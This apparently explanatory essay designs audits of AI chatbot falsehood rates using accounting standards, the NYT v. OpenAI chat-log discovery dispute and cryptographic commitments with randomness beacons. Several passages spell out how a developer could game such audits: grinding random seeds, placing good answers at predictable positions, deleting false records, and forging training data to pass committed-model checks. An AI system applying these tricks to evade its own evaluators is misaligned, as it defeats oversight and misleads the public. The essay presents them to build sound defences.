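ISA 500 notes that electronic files may become irretrievable after a certain period, and that auditors may need to ask the client to keep them. In the earlier example, an auditor looked at January's traffic in June, after some records had expired. A request before January could have preserved those records, at least the ones deleted on an automatic schedule. Stopping users from deleting their own conversations would be harder to justify, and in some places unlawful.

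These rules are changing slowly. ISA 240 (Revised) takes effect for financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2025). An amendment to AS 2315 takes effect on the same date, but it changes only the standard's paragraph on errors that do not come from sampling. In August, the IAASB (2026) proposed a revision of ISA 500, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for the final version. The existing ISA 500 applies until the revision comes into force.

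*IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, summarises the draft. The draft keeps the requirement on the accuracy and completeness of a client's information, and lists authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as further qualities that may matter. An auditor could reasonably check a chat log for all five.

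### Medicare auditors test the list first

Private insurers provide Medicare benefits to many older people in the United States under contract with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency. CMS audits how these insurers handle requests for treatment and drugs. The insurer first submits what CMS calls a universe, a table listing every case of a given type in the review period. Each row gives details such as when the request arrived and when the insurer decided it.

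CMS tests this table before relying on it. Its auditors choose some of the rows, and the insurer's staff open the same cases in their live systems while the auditors watch over a video link. If the dates or decisions don't match, the insurer has to correct the table and resubmit it. CMS's audit protocols allow up to three attempts. After a third failure, CMS issues an invalid data submission citation for each part of the audit it could not carry out.

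A certifier could use the same procedure on a developer's list of conversations, but it would need to check more than a few entries. If 5% of entries were wrong, a random check of ten would have about a 40% chance of finding an error, while a check of 60 would have about a 95% chance. Checking entries from the submitted list is a form of vouching, so it can reveal wrong entries but not missing ones. To find missing conversations, the certifier would have to start in the live system, choose a random hour, and look for that hour's conversations in the list.

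The penalty for an unusable table is also worth copying, because without it a developer with something to hide could keep sending defective exports until the auditor ran out of time and accepted whatever data it had.

### Phar-Mor and the stores the auditors visited

Phar-Mor, an Ohio-based discount drugstore chain with about 300 stores, went bankrupt in 1992 after its managers had hidden large losses for several years, mostly by overstating inventory, the goods in stock. A retailer calculates the cost of the goods it sold by adding the year's purchases to its opening inventory and subtracting the inventory left at the end of the year. If it overstates that remaining inventory by $1 million, its reported costs fall by $1 million and its reported profit rises by the same amount.

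Phar-Mor's auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, attended inventory counts at only a handful of stores each year and reportedly told the company well in advance which ones. The finance staff kept those stores' records accurate and put the false inventory into the other stores' accounts, so even a correct count at the visited stores would not reveal the fraud.

A court convicted Phar-Mor's president, Mickey Monus, in 1995, and a federal jury found Coopers & Lybrand liable to investors the following year. David Cottrell and Steven Glover, two accounting professors, described the evidence in *The CPA Journal* in 1997. The advance notice made the inventory counts nearly useless as a test of the other stores, but it was not the only reason the fraud lasted, because the auditors also missed many other warning signs.

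Under ISA 240 (Revised), auditors must make some of their procedures unpredictable, because people who know the usual tests can more easily hide things from auditors. The standard suggests visiting locations unannounced, changing the timing of tests, and using different sampling methods. For inventory, auditors can also count at all locations on the same date, which stops a company from moving goods between stores ahead of the auditors.

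Surprise alone is not enough if the sample is small. Phar-Mor had false inventory in nearly every store, so an unannounced visit to almost any of them could have exposed the fraud. If the company had concentrated the fraud in 30 of its 300 stores, four random visits would have had only about a 35% chance of reaching one of them. For a 95% chance, the auditors would have had to visit about 28 stores.

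Announcing in advance which week of a chat log the audit will cover would repeat the mistake at Phar-Mor. Tests for completeness can also become predictable. If the auditor always sends English questions on weekdays, a developer could learn to keep those records perfectly and be careless with the rest.

### When the client restricts the sample

Sometimes a client refuses to show the auditor certain records, or the records no longer exist. Auditors call this a scope limitation. They usually can't force a client to hand over records, but they can change the opinion they issue, which investors and lenders use to judge how far to rely on the accounts.

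The international rules are in ISA 705, the standard on modified opinions, to which ISA 240 (Revised) refers auditors who cannot obtain enough evidence about possible fraud. The outcome depends on how much the missing evidence could matter:

- If the possible errors are material, meaning large enough to influence readers, but confined to part of the accounts, the auditor issues a qualified opinion. It approves the accounts "except for" the possible effects of the gap.
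- If the possible errors could be both material and pervasive, affecting the accounts as a whole, the auditor issues a disclaimer of opinion and gives no view on them.

An adverse opinion, by contrast, means that the auditor obtained the evidence and concluded that the accounts as a whole were wrong.

When management imposes the restriction, ISA 705 requires the auditor to ask management to remove it and, if management refuses, to raise the matter with the board. If the effects could be pervasive, the auditor should resign where that is practical and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. The PCAOB's rules are stricter in that an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the company significantly restricts the audit. The US securities regulator generally does not accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has qualified its opinion over a scope limitation, so listed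 companies have a strong reason to give the auditor access.

A refusal is also evidence. Under ISA 500, the absence of information can count as audit evidence, and ISA 240 (Revised) lists denied access, missing documents, unusual delays and "controls or audit logs being switched off" among possible signs of fraud. Anthropic switched off some of its logging through a configuration mistake, so such a sign is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove dishonesty.

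A truthfulness certifier could use the same scheme. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 answers, finds 45 false, and has good evidence that the log is complete. The wording could then be:

> In our opinion, Model A's falsehood rate from January to March was below the limit of 2%. We tested the developer's log for completeness, drew 3,000 answers from it at random and found that 45 were false. The upper confidence bound is 1.92%.

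Now suppose the developer withholds all medical conversations. The auditor can name the excluded class and has checked its size, but knows nothing about its falsehood rate. A qualified certificate might read:

> The developer did not give us access to medical conversations, which made up 10% of answers. For the other answers, Model A's falsehood rate from January to March was below the 2% limit, with an upper confidence bound of 1.92%. We cannot rule out a rate as high as 11.7% for all answers.

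The last figure assumes that every medical answer was false (0.9 × 1.92% + 0.1 × 100%). That is very unlikely, but printing the figure shows readers how much the certificate depends on answers nobody outside the company has seen. A shorter version that left out the medical exclusion would seriously mislead readers, especially those choosing a chatbot for health advice.

If the developer won't let the auditor test for completeness at all, the auditor cannot tell how many answers are missing or what they were about. The gap could then affect the whole result, and a disclaimer would be appropriate:

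> We do not express an opinion on Model A's falsehood rate. The developer did not let us test whether its log was complete, and we could not estimate how many answers were missing or how often they were false.

This version omits the 45 false answers because advertisers and journalists are likely to repeat a published percentage without the disclaimer.

The certifier also needs a rule for very small gaps, or every corrupted file would lead to a qualification. In the example, the auditor could issue a clean certificate if it had good evidence that the missing share was below the 0.08% worked out earlier. Above that, it would have to modify the certificate unless it had other evidence about the missing answers. A certifier might also refuse to accept certificates with scope qualifications, as the US securities regulator does. That would make it harder for developers to exclude a troublesome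 subject and advertise the rest.

### The Gujarat experiment

The rules so far depend on the auditor wanting to find the truth. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how changing the way auditors are paid affects their honesty. Certain industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay a private firm to audit their pollution. The firm measured emissions at the plant and reported them to the state regulator.

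The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a new system and left the others in the old one. For plants in the new system, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technical staff made back-checks, returning to a random selection of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the back-checks.

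Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive more accurate reports.

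The researchers changed several things together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Central payment might have achieved little without back-checks, for example. The plants were also very different from software companies, and a developer's auditor might worry more about its reputation than a small environmental consultancy does. Still, a randomised comparison with independent measurements is much better evidence about auditors' incentives than a collection of scandals.

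The auditors in Gujarat failed differently from those at Phar-Mor. They could take their own measurements at the plant, but they reported flattering numbers, so the client did not need to arrange a flattering sample. For a truthfulness certificate, the comparable risk is lenient grading. A certifier could reduce this risk by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a pool that all developers pay into, and having a second team regrade some of the answers without seeing the original marks.

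The readings just below the limit also suggest a check for certifiers that oversee many audits. If many audits of the size in the example reported 44 to 47 false answers, just few enough to pass, and hardly any reported 48 to 51, the certifier would have good reason to regrade them.

### Where the comparison with accounting fails

Accountants record each transaction at least twice. When the furniture maker sells its chairs, the $12,000 appears both as revenue and as cash or money the shop owes. A clerk who removes the revenue also has to explain the cash, or the books will not balance. A developer, however, can delete a conversation without unbalancing anything. The conversation may leave other traces, such as charges to a paying customer or records of computer use, but free users aren't billed, and the developer holds these records too. The records would also have to be precise enough to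 reveal one missing answer in 1,200.

Financial auditors can also ask outsiders to confirm a client's records. A bank has its own record of the client's balance, and a customer has its own record of what it owes the client. Auditors write to them directly and keep control of the letters, and ISA 240 (Revised) treats a client's refusal to allow this as a possible warning sign. Chatbot users seldom keep separate records of what the chatbot told them. The auditor would have to contact them through the developer or learn who they are, and users who agreed to help might have different kinds of conversations from those who did not.

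Privacy creates a problem even when everyone cooperates. A conversation about a pregnancy or a criminal charge can do serious harm if it reaches the wrong person. Accountants also see private information, such as salaries and medical bills, and have a duty to keep it confidential. But an auditor of chat logs would read what people wrote when they thought no person was reading, and a random sample would include many users who had never heard of the audit. A developer may therefore have a good reason to restrict access, even though the restriction makes the sample unreliable.

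Finally, graders may disagree about whether an answer is false. An auditor can usually establish whether an invoice was for $12,000, but whether a chatbot's summary of a disputed medical study contains a falsehood may depend on which expert reads it. Financial auditors have similar trouble with estimates, such as the value of a company's unsold goods, but much of their evidence consists of amounts and dates that two people can compare. If graders disagreed about only 1% of the 3,000 answers, 30 answers would be in dispute, and a single answer can make the difference between a pass and a failure. The certifier therefore needs to set a rule for settling disagreements before anyone knows which result the rule would produce.

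## The court fight over a sample of ChatGPT conversations

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for copying its articles. Other news publishers and groups of authors brought similar cases, and a federal court in Manhattan is handling many of them together. The publishers claim that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its answers, and they needed a sample from OpenAI's traffic log to show how often this happens. The argument over that sample has lasted more than two years. Although the cases are about copyright rather than truthfulness, the court filings record in unusual detail what can happen when outsiders ask a developer for its traffic.

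The publishers made their request during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides the discovery disputes, and the losing side can take its objections to District Judge Sidney Stein.

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

In May 2024 the publishers asked for conversations related to their content. OpenAI (2025) said it could not easily search for them, because it compresses old conversations for long-term storage and only a few details, such as the date, remain readable. To find every mention of the New York Times, it would have to decompress billions of conversations. The two sides therefore agreed on using a sample but disagreed about its size. In May 2025 the publishers proposed a method that required more than 1.4 billion conversations. By July they were asking for 120 million, or 5 million for each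 of the 24 months from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million.

OpenAI estimated that it would need about 12 weeks to prepare and de-identify 20 million conversations, and about 36 weeks for 120 million. In a sworn declaration, OpenAI employee Vincent Monaco put de-identification of the smaller sample at three to four weeks (quoted in News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI's expert argued that 20 million conversations were enough to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduced the plaintiff publishers' work.

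The arithmetic mostly supports that expert. According to OpenAI, the publishers' own expert expected between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations to contain relevant output. A random sample of 20 million should then include between

20,000,000 × 0.00001 = 200 and 20,000,000 × 0.00006 = 1,200

relevant conversations. A count of 200 has a 95% margin of error of about 14% in either direction. With 120 million conversations the expected count would be 1,200 and the margin about 6%, which is better but probably wouldn't change anyone's view of how common the copying is.

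The larger sample would have been much more useful for comparing one month with another. Twenty million conversations over 24 months is about 833,000 a month, of which only about eight would be relevant at the lower estimate. That count could vary by chance from 3 to 14, so the publishers would struggle to tell whether copying had doubled after OpenAI released a new model. With 5 million conversations a month, they could expect about 50 relevant ones, varying from roughly 37 to 64.

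A truthfulness auditor needs far fewer records because falsehoods are much more common than copied articles. At a falsehood rate of 2%, the 3,000 answers in the example certificate would include about 60 false ones.

The publishers accepted 20 million conversations as a first step. The court said this was less than 0.05% of all the logs, which implies more than 40 billion in total. The small share is not a problem if the sample is random.

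In August 2025 the publishers sent OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations, which they had picked from metadata that OpenAI had supplied. An auditor would want a similar arrangement. OpenAI controlled the sampling frame, but the publishers chose the sample without seeing the text of the conversations. However, OpenAI then knew which records the publishers wanted and held those records for another four months.

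### Search hits in place of the whole sample

In October 2025 the publishers asked OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations. They say OpenAI had agreed to do this and then backed out. OpenAI says it had agreed only to create a sample that the two sides would then search. On 30 October it filed a proposal to have software search the sample for agreed terms and for short runs of words (n-grams) that also appear in the publishers' articles. OpenAI would hand over the conversations that matched. The publishers would receive only metadata for the rest, which is more than 99.99% of the sample by the estimate above. This metadata would include, for example, labels from classifiers, which are programs that sort conversations by topic or purpose.

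National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) calls the conversations that OpenAI wanted to hand over "cherry-picked". That is a little unfair, because cherry-picking means holding back the damaging records, and OpenAI would have searched for them. The publishers could also have estimated how common the matches were, because they would have known how many conversations were searched. For example, 600 matches in the 20 million conversations would give a rate of 0.003%.

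The estimate would still depend on how well the search worked. An n-gram search finds a paragraph that ChatGPT copied word for word, but it can miss a close paraphrase. Suppose the sample contained 600 relevant conversations and the search found 480. The other 120 would be among almost 20 million unmatched conversations. If the publishers were allowed to read 3,000 of those, chosen at random, they would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 120. To find out what the first search had missed, they would need to run other searches on the whole sample, which OpenAI's proposal did not give them.

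Search terms would hardly work for finding false answers. They can find copies of an article because the copies share its wording, but false answers have no wording in common. A search for "ibuprofen" and "lisinopril" returns both the answers that warn about the interaction and those that deny it. A developer could instead run its own fact-checking model over the log, hand over the answers the model marked as false, and provide only labels for the others, but the certificate would then depend on the developer's grading.

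An auditor could check that grading if the developer also let it sample the unmarked answers. Suppose 3% of all answers are false and the developer's model misses a third of them. About 1% of the unmarked answers would then be false, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about 30, enough to expose the problem. But an auditor who can sample the unmarked answers at random can just as easily sample the whole log.

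The publishers and OpenAI also disagreed about which conversations were relevant. In November the publishers claimed that 14% to 24% were, because a research paper had put that share in a category called "Seeking Information". OpenAI (2025) replied that a question about how to poach an egg has no bearing on the publishers' claims. Under the publishers' broader definition, 2.8 million to 4.8 million conversations in the sample would be relevant, more than two thousand times as many as under the narrower one.

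### The case for privacy

The users whose conversations the publishers wanted had no part in the lawsuit and no opportunity to object. OpenAI told the court that people ask ChatGPT about their immigration status and finances, and get its help with intimate letters to their partners. OpenAI's standard de-identification process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but a stranger could still read private details that don't directly identify anyone, such as a user's illness or a company's confidential source code.

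Sometimes the details in a conversation are enough to identify the writer. OpenAI (2025) gave the example of America Online, which in 2006 published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names. Two New York Times reporters identified one of the users.

A protective order restricted what the two sides could do with confidential evidence. OpenAI argued that such an order can't prevent the first intrusion, when the other side's lawyers and experts read the conversation. It cited *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which an appeals court overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations because the lower court had not limited it to relevant ones. In *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), a judge had told the two sides to use search terms on chats from a weight-loss service, partly to keep users' irrelevant personal details out of the case. OpenAI noted that its case involved 8,000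 times as many conversations.

The Times had also resisted handing over 82,150 records of its own use of OpenAI's models, partly to protect its reporters' confidential work, and Wang had refused to compel it. OpenAI asked why people outside the lawsuit should get less protection than a party to it. Some outside commentators were equally worried, and *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* said the order should scare even readers who hoped OpenAI would lose.

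The publishers called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" in a letter to Wang (News Plaintiffs, 2025). OpenAI certainly had other reasons to withhold evidence of copying. But whatever its motives, a user loses privacy when a stranger reads about her illness, and people who expect strangers to read their conversations may stop asking about such things.

A truthfulness audit would expose 3,000 people instead of millions, but human graders might read every sampled conversation closely, whereas the publishers' experts would search most of the ChatGPT conversations by machine. A certifier also can't adopt OpenAI's proposal to protect users by discarding irrelevant conversations, because every answer in the population counts towards the falsehood rate.

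### The rulings and the Anthropic precedent

On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why de-identification and the protective order were inadequate. She also cited *Concord v. Anthropic*, a California case in which music publishers are suing the developer of Claude. In May 2025, a judge in that case had ordered Anthropic to produce a complete sample of 5 million records.

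OpenAI objected that Anthropic had offered the records in *Concord* without filtering them for relevance, so the California judge never had to decide whether users' privacy required a filter. OpenAI seems to be right, which makes the case a weak precedent for forcing a developer to hand over an unfiltered sample. It is still useful to a certifier as an example of a developer agreeing to do so.

The sizes of the two samples are not directly comparable, because each of Anthropic's records was a single prompt and its answer, while each of OpenAI's was a whole conversation, which can contain many prompts and answers. Whole conversations reveal more about a user, but a grader may need the earlier messages to judge whether an answer is false.

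On 3 December Wang refused to reconsider. She accepted that the privacy concerns were "sincere" but found three safeguards sufficient, which the National Law Review lists as the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and the protective order. She also held that the entire sample was relevant. Conversations that reproduced articles could support the publishers' claims. The others could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission, because OpenAI argues that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to the publishers' work. Anyone estimating a rate also needs both groups. OpenAI maintained that classifier labels could provide the same information, but the publishers would then have had to trust the labels.

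Wang also asked why OpenAI had de-identified all 20 million conversations if it never meant to hand them all over. OpenAI answered that it always de-identifies conversations before analysing their content, even when no person will read them.

Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". He could overturn a magistrate judge's orders of this kind only on one of those grounds, so he did not have to decide whether he would have struck the same balance himself. He thought the privacy interest was weaker than in the wiretapping case, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

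### Redactions and 88 million older conversations

OpenAI had already delivered the sample on 15 December. It had warned in November that it would strengthen its de-identification if it had to hand over everything. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI used an AI tool that made more than 19 billion redactions, or about a thousand per conversation. They quote Wang as telling OpenAI at a hearing on 15 January that it had added redactions "to the point that the data is unusable". A week later OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions. The publishers say this version still hid many of their names and web addresses, making their articles harder to search for.

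On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the conversations date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as "recently discovered" and says that Wang left the privacy terms to a confidential settlement conference.

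The publishers' later filings describe two sets, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, that OpenAI had assembled for its own tests. Together they are more than four times as large as the first set, but they are a poorer guide to ChatGPT's traffic as a whole, and OpenAI called them "non-representative". They are valuable to the publishers because they may show what the model did before the filter, but an auditor could not use them to certify a model that runs with a filter.

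### The sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct during discovery. The court has not established the allegations that follow, and much of the supporting testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion.

The publishers allege that OpenAI misled the court for two years by saying that it could not search its logs for their content. They say that Monaco admitted in April 2026 that OpenAI could search output logs and had compiled the set of 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023. They allege that OpenAI concealed this set during months of negotiations over a sample. They also say that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and continued deleting them after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to stop deleting any output logs.

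OpenAI denies wrongdoing. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a statement in which its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, referred to "blatantly false allegations". In May, OpenAI had told the publishers that the 78 million conversations had been available since April 2025 on a computer it had set up for them to inspect its training data. The publishers replied that this made no sense, because OpenAI had spent months opposing their request for the same set. In its formal response in August, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It also said it had spent millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. Microsoft also opposed the sanctions motion.

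There is no sign of a ruling so far. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a chronology with entries up to 30 October 2026, lists none, though OpenAI chooses what to include. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting in early November for a decision on summary judgment, which could settle claims without a trial.

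The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, and to find that the logs show, or would have shown, substantial copying of their work. Under the federal rules, a judge may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them if that party intended to keep them from the other side. Financial auditors who face a scope limitation count an item they cannot test as an error, without needing proof of intent. A certifier would do better to adopt the auditors' rule, since it will rarely be able to show why a record disappeared.

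### What each order secured

The orders gave the publishers only part of what an auditor would need.

| Order | Selection | Completeness | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025: keep logs due for deletion | Not at issue | Partly, for later logs only | Not at issue |
| November and December 2025: produce all 20 million | Yes, with no filter for relevance | No, retained consumer logs only | No limit on redactions |
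| January 2026: earlier orders upheld | Yes, as before | No | No |
| March 2026: produce 88 million more | No, OpenAI had assembled the sets | No, older conversations only | Privacy terms left for later |

The November order formally secured the publishers' selection, but OpenAI replaced some of the conversations on their list. According to the publishers, it replaced more than a million because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". Together these are almost 9% of the sample, which the publishers round up to 10%. Their expert concluded that the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched material from the web.

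If the losses were unrelated to content, and OpenAI chose the replacements at random, the estimates would still be sound. But if relevant conversations were twice as likely as others to disappear, their count would fall by about a tenth, which is less than the margin of error on a count of 200. In the example certificate, however, a drop of the same size could reduce 50 false answers to 45 and turn a failure into a pass.

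None of the orders could make the sampling frame complete. Wang's November *Order* describes the sample as "retained, anonymized consumer ChatGPT output logs", so the sample excludes anything OpenAI had not kept. The publishers say OpenAI had destroyed billions of conversations that users had deleted or held with saving switched off, as well as nearly all records from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI said it did not control the logs of its business customers. The preservation order applied only from May 2025. OpenAI fought it because it required the company to keep conversations that users had chosen to delete, and says it has since restored users' control over their chats. In February 2026, Wang said that "how and whether" OpenAI had complied was still at issue.

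The privacy measures also made the sample less usable. OpenAI originally planned to filter the conversations first and release a small number with ordinary de-identification. When the court ruled out the filter, OpenAI redacted the whole sample more heavily. A certifier could avoid this by agreeing in advance on what the developer may redact and testing the redaction process on a few hundred conversations outside the sample.

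An auditor may need more than readable text. In March 2025, OpenAI told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs. A truthfulness auditor would need at least the fields that show which model produced each answer and whether it searched the web.

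## Fixing the log before the random draw

The publishers suing OpenAI chose their 20 million conversations in August 2025 and received them in December, with almost 9% replaced. They had no simple way to confirm that OpenAI had left the others unchanged. A developer can prevent such doubts by publishing a commitment, a short value, before anyone draws the sample. The value reveals nothing about the conversations, but if the developer later changes a record, an auditor who requests that record will detect the change.

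### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a hash that looks unrelated. Cryptographers also want collision resistance, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but the best general method of finding one for a 256-bit hash takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

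If a developer publishes the hash of a conversation in January and hands over the text in June, the auditor can hash the text again and compare the two hashes. If someone has changed "do not interact" to "interact", they will differ.

A plain hash can reveal a short record. Suppose a user asks "Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril?" and the model answers "Yes." A stranger could hash millions of likely questions followed by "Yes" or "No" and look for a match. To prevent this, the developer adds a random value to each record before hashing it. The stranger would then have to guess the random value too, which is infeasible if it is 256 bits long.

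Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give the standard definition. A commitment scheme takes a message m and a random value ρ and returns

com = Commit(m; ρ).

The developer opens a commitment by revealing m and ρ, so that anyone can recompute com. The scheme is hiding if com leaks nothing about m, and binding if nobody can feasibly open the same com to two different messages. With a hash function H, the developer can use com = H(ρ ‖ m), where ‖ means "followed by". Collision resistance makes this binding, and the random value ρ makes it hiding.

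### A tree over eight conversations

A developer could publish a separate commitment for every record, but a billion of them would take up 32 gigabytes. A Merkle tree condenses them into one hash, the root.

Take eight conversations with commitments h1 to h8. The developer hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left:

- h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78
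- h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34) and h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78)
- root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

Suppose the ibuprofen conversation is number 6 and the auditor has only the root. The developer hands over the conversation, its random value and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The auditor computes h6 from the conversation and the random value, and then

- h56 = H(h5 ‖ h6)
- h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78)
- root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678).

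If the result matches the published root, the conversation is the one the developer committed to. The proof also confirms its position, because the supplied hashes go on the left, the right and the left again, and only position 6 has that pattern. The developer therefore can't answer a request for conversation 6 with conversation 7.

Doubling the number of records adds one hash to each proof. Since 2^30 is just over a billion, a proof for one record in a log of a billion takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, and the proofs for 3,000 records take less than 3 megabytes.

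In the example, the hash h5 is the commitment to another person's conversation, which the auditor did not select. If the commitments were made without the random values, the auditor could test guesses about what that person had written.

AI researchers already use Merkle trees to fix other kinds of data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses them to commit to a model's training data, then selects batches with a sampler whose choices others can check.

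### Commit, then draw

In the example certificate the auditor samples answers, so each record in the tree would be one answer together with the messages that came before it. The audit would then run as follows:

1. Before the period begins, the certifier fixes the sample size, the definition of a record, and the source and time of the seed, the random number that will determine the sample.
2. At the end of the period, the developer publishes the root and the number of records, N.
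3. After that, a source that neither the developer nor the auditor controls produces the seed.
4. The auditor computes 3,000 positions from the seed. Anyone else can repeat the calculation and get the same positions.
5. The developer opens exactly those records, handing over each one with its random value and its hashes.
6. The auditor checks every proof against the root and grades the answers. If the developer refuses to open a record, or its proof fails, the auditor counts it as a falsehood.

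To find the position for draw number i, the auditor can use

position = 1 + (H(seed ‖ i) mod N),

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. In the tree of eight, a hash that leaves a remainder of 5 selects record 6. If a position comes up twice, the auditor moves on to the next draw.

If the auditor counts unopened records as false, the developer gains nothing by losing them. In the earlier log of a million answers, 30,000 are false. If the developer deletes 15,000 of the false ones and the auditor draws 3,000 answers from what is left, the auditor should expect about 46 false answers, and the model will probably pass. But if the developer has already published a root for the whole million, the auditor draws from all of them and should expect 45 false answers and 45 that the developer cannot open. The total of 90 is the same as if the developer had deleted nothing. The rule also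 penalizes an honest developer who loses records because of unreliable storage, but such a developer can keep backups.

The steps protect the sample only in this order. If the seed were published before the root, the developer could compute which positions would be sampled, put 3,000 good answers there and place the other records elsewhere. Every proof would succeed, and the developer would not have deleted or altered any records.

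The developer also has to announce the number of records, N, before the seed is drawn. Every sampled position depends on N, so a developer that announced it afterwards could reclassify a few records at the end of the log as test messages, see how the sample changed, and keep the total that suited it best.

Luck and colleagues show that an audit can fail if the developer commits to a model after seeing the audit data. They studied schemes in which a developer commits to a model and then proves, without revealing the model, that it performs well on an auditor's data. In their attack, a developer who sees that data before committing forges training data that produces a model with over 99% accuracy on the audit data and less than 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The commitment is still binding and the proof is still valid. Six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly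 vulnerable. Their remedy is to test on data that is independent of the model and of its training data.

### Where the seed comes from

A developer that chose the seed could search for a favourable one. Suppose the true falsehood rate is 3%, and the developer has already run a fact-checker over its log. A random sample of 3,000 has about one chance in 3 million of containing 47 or fewer false answers, few enough to pass. The developer could try seeds until it found such a sample. This would take an ordinary computer a few hours at most. With a true rate of 2.2%, it would need to try only about 120 seeds.

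Letting the auditor choose the sample creates a different risk. In *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (2019), Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues point out that a malicious auditor with an insider's help could steer a supposedly random sample towards too few faults or too many. An auditor hoping for repeat business might want too few. If a developer failed and accused an honest auditor of rigging the sample, the auditor would struggle to disprove it.

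Kelsey and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST runs a randomness beacon, a public service that releases new random numbers at fixed times. The beacon, still labelled a beta version, posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each release carries a number, a date, a signature and the hash of the previous release, so that the operator can't rewrite an old value unnoticed. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, one aim of the project is to stop auditors from biasing selections and the people they audit from knowing the selections in advance.

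The certifier has to name the exact release in advance, such as the one at noon on 7 April. If the developer could choose any release from that day, it would have 1,440 seeds to pick from, and with an actual falsehood rate of 2.2%, about a dozen of them would let it pass. The rule also needs a fallback in case a release fails, such as using the next successful one. The University of Colorado runs a beacon called CURBy that gets its randomness from measurements on pairs of entangled photons. In its first 40 days it succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *CURBy*. An auditor without a fallback would have had to improvise on the other 20.

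Outsiders also have to trust the operator, who could learn a number early and pass it on. Combining several beacons reduces this risk. In the design by Kelsey and colleagues, every release from a beacon includes a commitment to part of that beacon's next release, so no beacon can choose its value after seeing the others'. A user who combines them gets a good random number even if only one beacon is honest.

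The developer and auditor could also generate a seed by joint coin tossing. The developer picks a random number a and publishes a commitment to it. The auditor then announces a random number b, the developer reveals a, and both compute the seed as H(a ‖ b). Neither can steer the result, because the auditor chooses b without knowing a and the developer cannot change a after hearing b.

The developer learns the seed slightly before the auditor does. If it dislikes the sample, it can claim to have lost the value *a* and ask to start again. For a model exactly at the 2% limit, allowing one restart would raise the chance of passing from just under 5% to about 9%. The certifier should therefore treat a failure to reveal *a* as a failed audit.

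### VeriLLM's seed

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sequence for a different purpose, in a network where strangers' computers run a language model and check each other's work. Each computer that checks a calculation first commits, through a Merkle root, to the intermediate numbers it computed. The system then derives random numbers from the participants' own commitments and uses them to pick which entries the computer must reveal.

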